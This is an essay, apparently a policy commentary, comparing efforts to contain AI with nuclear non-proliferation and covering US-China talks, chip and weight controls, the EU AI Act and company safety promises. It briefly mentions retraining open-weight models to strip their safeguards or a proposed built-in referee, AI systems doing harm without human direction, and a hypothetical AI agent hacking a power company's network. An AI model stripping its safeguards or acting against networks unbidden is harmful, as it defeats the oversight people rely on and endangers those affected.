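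In March 1963, President Kennedy feared that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. *Regresa la competencia con armas nucleares*, a 2024 commentary in Datanoticias, notes that there are only nine and concludes that non-proliferation works when governments make it a priority.

Naím might have had other kinds of nuclear spread in mind. Russia had just announced that it would station nuclear weapons in Belarus, and Iran was enriching uranium to levels close to those a bomb requires. These were good reasons to worry about the future, but a policy hasn't failed just because someone gets past it.

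Naím himself took the more favourable view in April 2024. In *Let's talk about nuclear weapons*, he calls the fact that only nine countries have nuclear weapons perhaps "the most underappreciated achievement of the past 80 years". He recalls that after Hiroshima experts thought nobody could stop proliferation, which is roughly what he had written the previous May. He gives much of the credit to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Brazil, Argentina, Libya and South Africa abandoned their programmes, and Sweden and Switzerland explored the idea of a bomb but never built one. He mentions neither AI nor his earlier column.

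Naím doesn't expect the success of nuclear non-proliferation to last, and he calls the regime weaker than ever. If Iran got a bomb, Saudi Arabia might want one, and then Turkey. He also worries that terrorists or drug traffickers could obtain a weapon.

Naím leaves out much of what made the treaty work. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could do without a bomb partly because the United States promised to defend them. Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Persuading a country to give up advanced AI would be harder, because it would lose better medicine and faster growth, whereas Sweden lost little in peacetime by having no bomb.

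### Uranium, chips and weights

AI is also physically harder to contain than nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Producing plutonium takes a reactor and a plant to extract it from the spent fuel. Inspectors can weigh the plutonium, and it can't be copied the way software can.

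Advanced AI chips are somewhat easier to contain. Only a few companies can make them, all with machines from one Dutch supplier, ASML, and a data centre with 100,000 chips uses too much electricity to hide easily. But smugglers can carry chips in ordinary luggage, and customers can rent computing power from another country. Most chips do harmless work, and a ban would stop far too much of it.

A model's weights, its trained parameters, are only a file. Those of DeepSeek's R1 take up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Meta's first Llama model would have been a much better example for Naím to use here than nuclear weapons. In February 2023 Meta offered its weights only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online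 for everyone.

The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman, in *The one danger that should unite the US and China* (2025), attributes the difference to who owns the technology. A handful of states controlled nuclear weapons, so the two largest were able to negotiate limits that curbed their spread. But private companies are creating AI, and some give it away. Friedman asks readers to imagine a world where everyone has a "nuclear bazooka". The comparison is exaggerated, because most people use AI for harmless things and defenders can use it against attackers.

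AI is most likely to be contained before a model's weights leave its developer. Few companies can build the most capable models, and they need enormous data centres to do it. Even then, control would only delay others from gaining the same capability, since training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year.

### A problem for more than one country

*El naciente orden internacional* (2024), a column Naím published in La Nación in May, lists the threat from AI among the problems that no country can solve alone, along with global warming, nuclear proliferation, migration and pandemics. Solving such problems is what economists call a public good. Naím's example of a public good is a lighthouse, which can guide several ships at once without being used up. National governments pay for public goods at home, but there is no world government to pay for global ones.

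Naím describes earlier ways of coping. Empires such as Rome imposed order by force. In the twentieth century the United States tried organisations open to all, such as the United Nations, and then, because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union, smaller groups of strong allies, such as NATO. He thinks this second arrangement is weakening as more countries reject American leadership. He complains that Washington and Beijing are each racing to build a more powerful, and therefore more dangerous, AI system than the other's instead of cooperating to reduce the risks.

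The lighthouse is an imperfect comparison for AI because a single developer can undo containment for everybody by publishing a dangerous model, while a lighthouse needs only one country to build it. But most of the leading developers are in the United States or China, so an agreement between those two countries would cover a large part of the problem.

In July 2024 Naím told Toro Nader that the United States and China are condemned to compete but also to collaborate, and that their negotiations would bring very good surprises and very bad ones. He recalled that scientists from different countries had worked together to develop Covid vaccines in record time while politicians fought over ventilators and prices. The same year he told EFE that some state regulation of AI was "indispensable", even though innovation would outpace it.

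A person can believe without contradiction that governments must try to control AI and that they will fail, as the economic commentator Martin Wolf (2026) does in *Por que o mundo precisa regulamentar a IA*. But Naím's reason for pessimism changed between 2023 and 2024. He first blamed the technology, which nobody can uninvent, and later blamed governments, which could cooperate but don't. Governments sometimes change their minds, so his later view leaves options other than adapting.

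### Can Trump and Xi cooperate on AI?

Friedman has gone further than Naím in arguing for cooperation. In *Controlar la IA es ahora más importante que la rivalidad* (Friedman, 2026), published on 23 September as Xi Jinping was about to visit Washington, he urged Trump and Xi to act together before a crisis forced them to, when it might be too late. He opened the article with Trump's prediction in early 2020 that the coronavirus would miraculously disappear by April. In *Es hora de dar la voz de alarma sobre la IA* (2026), he accused the large American and Chinese AI companies of hiding how little they understand their own models.

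In his 2025 column, Naím describes a detailed plan he developed with Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft. Every AI system in the participating countries would include a "trust adjudicator", an internal referee that checks each action before the system carries it out. The referee would apply each country's written laws and, where there were none, widely shared principles such as honesty and respect for life. The United States and China would then trade AI products only with countries that accepted the scheme.

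The plan has a serious gap, because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers could remove the referee. Chinese law also bans political speech that American law protects, so the two countries would have trouble agreeing on what a product sold in both should allow. Friedman admits that the plan may be impossible. But he also considers AI systems that do harm without human direction, a danger that Naím's 2023 column leaves out. A system that nobody controls would threaten both countries, which gives them some reason to cooperate despite their rivalry.

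In *The AI danger that matters most?*, the *Washington Post* columnist Marc Thiessen (2026) thinks the greater danger is that Americans panic and slow down. A country that fell behind in missiles during the Cold War could build more, but he argues that a country that falls behind in AI may never catch up, because better systems help to build the next ones. This is a good argument against pausing alone, but a weaker one against a joint agreement. Each side would then need to check on the other, though, and while satellites could count missile silos, they can't show what a data centre is training.

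Most other writers on the summit wanted something smaller. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, thought neither country was ready to slow down but both had plenty to discuss. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wrote that success would mean each side knew enough about the other's fears and precautions to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. She reported that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster had warned that safety talks might be another attempt to contain China. That suspicion is hard to dispel while Washington restricts chip sales.

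At the summit, the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which reported no major breakthroughs. The channel doesn't stop either country from building anything, but it could matter if, say, an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network and Beijing had to decide within hours whether it was under attack. Biden and Xi had accepted a firmer limit in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

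A week after the summit, Gina Raimondo (2026) argued in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* for competing and cooperating at once, much as Naím had in 2024. She had run the chip controls as Biden's commerce secretary. Naím is not known to have commented on the summit.

### Partial controls in 2026

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers than most other attempts to control AI. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and restrict their sale in Europe. It can also fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much less of a threat to developers with no business in Europe, and a fine can't retrieve model weights that have already been published. The law may also miss some of the riskiest work, because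 Article 2 exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

Much of the restraint within AI companies comes from their own promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its most severe risks below limits set in advance. But each company sets its own limits, judges for itself whether a model has crossed them and can rewrite its framework. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

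The United Nations talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, involve far more countries but do not yet stop any army from developing or using these weapons. The talks have gone on for more than a decade, and the United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. Even a strict treaty on weapons would leave companies free to train and publish the general-purpose models that a militia could adapt to guide a drone.
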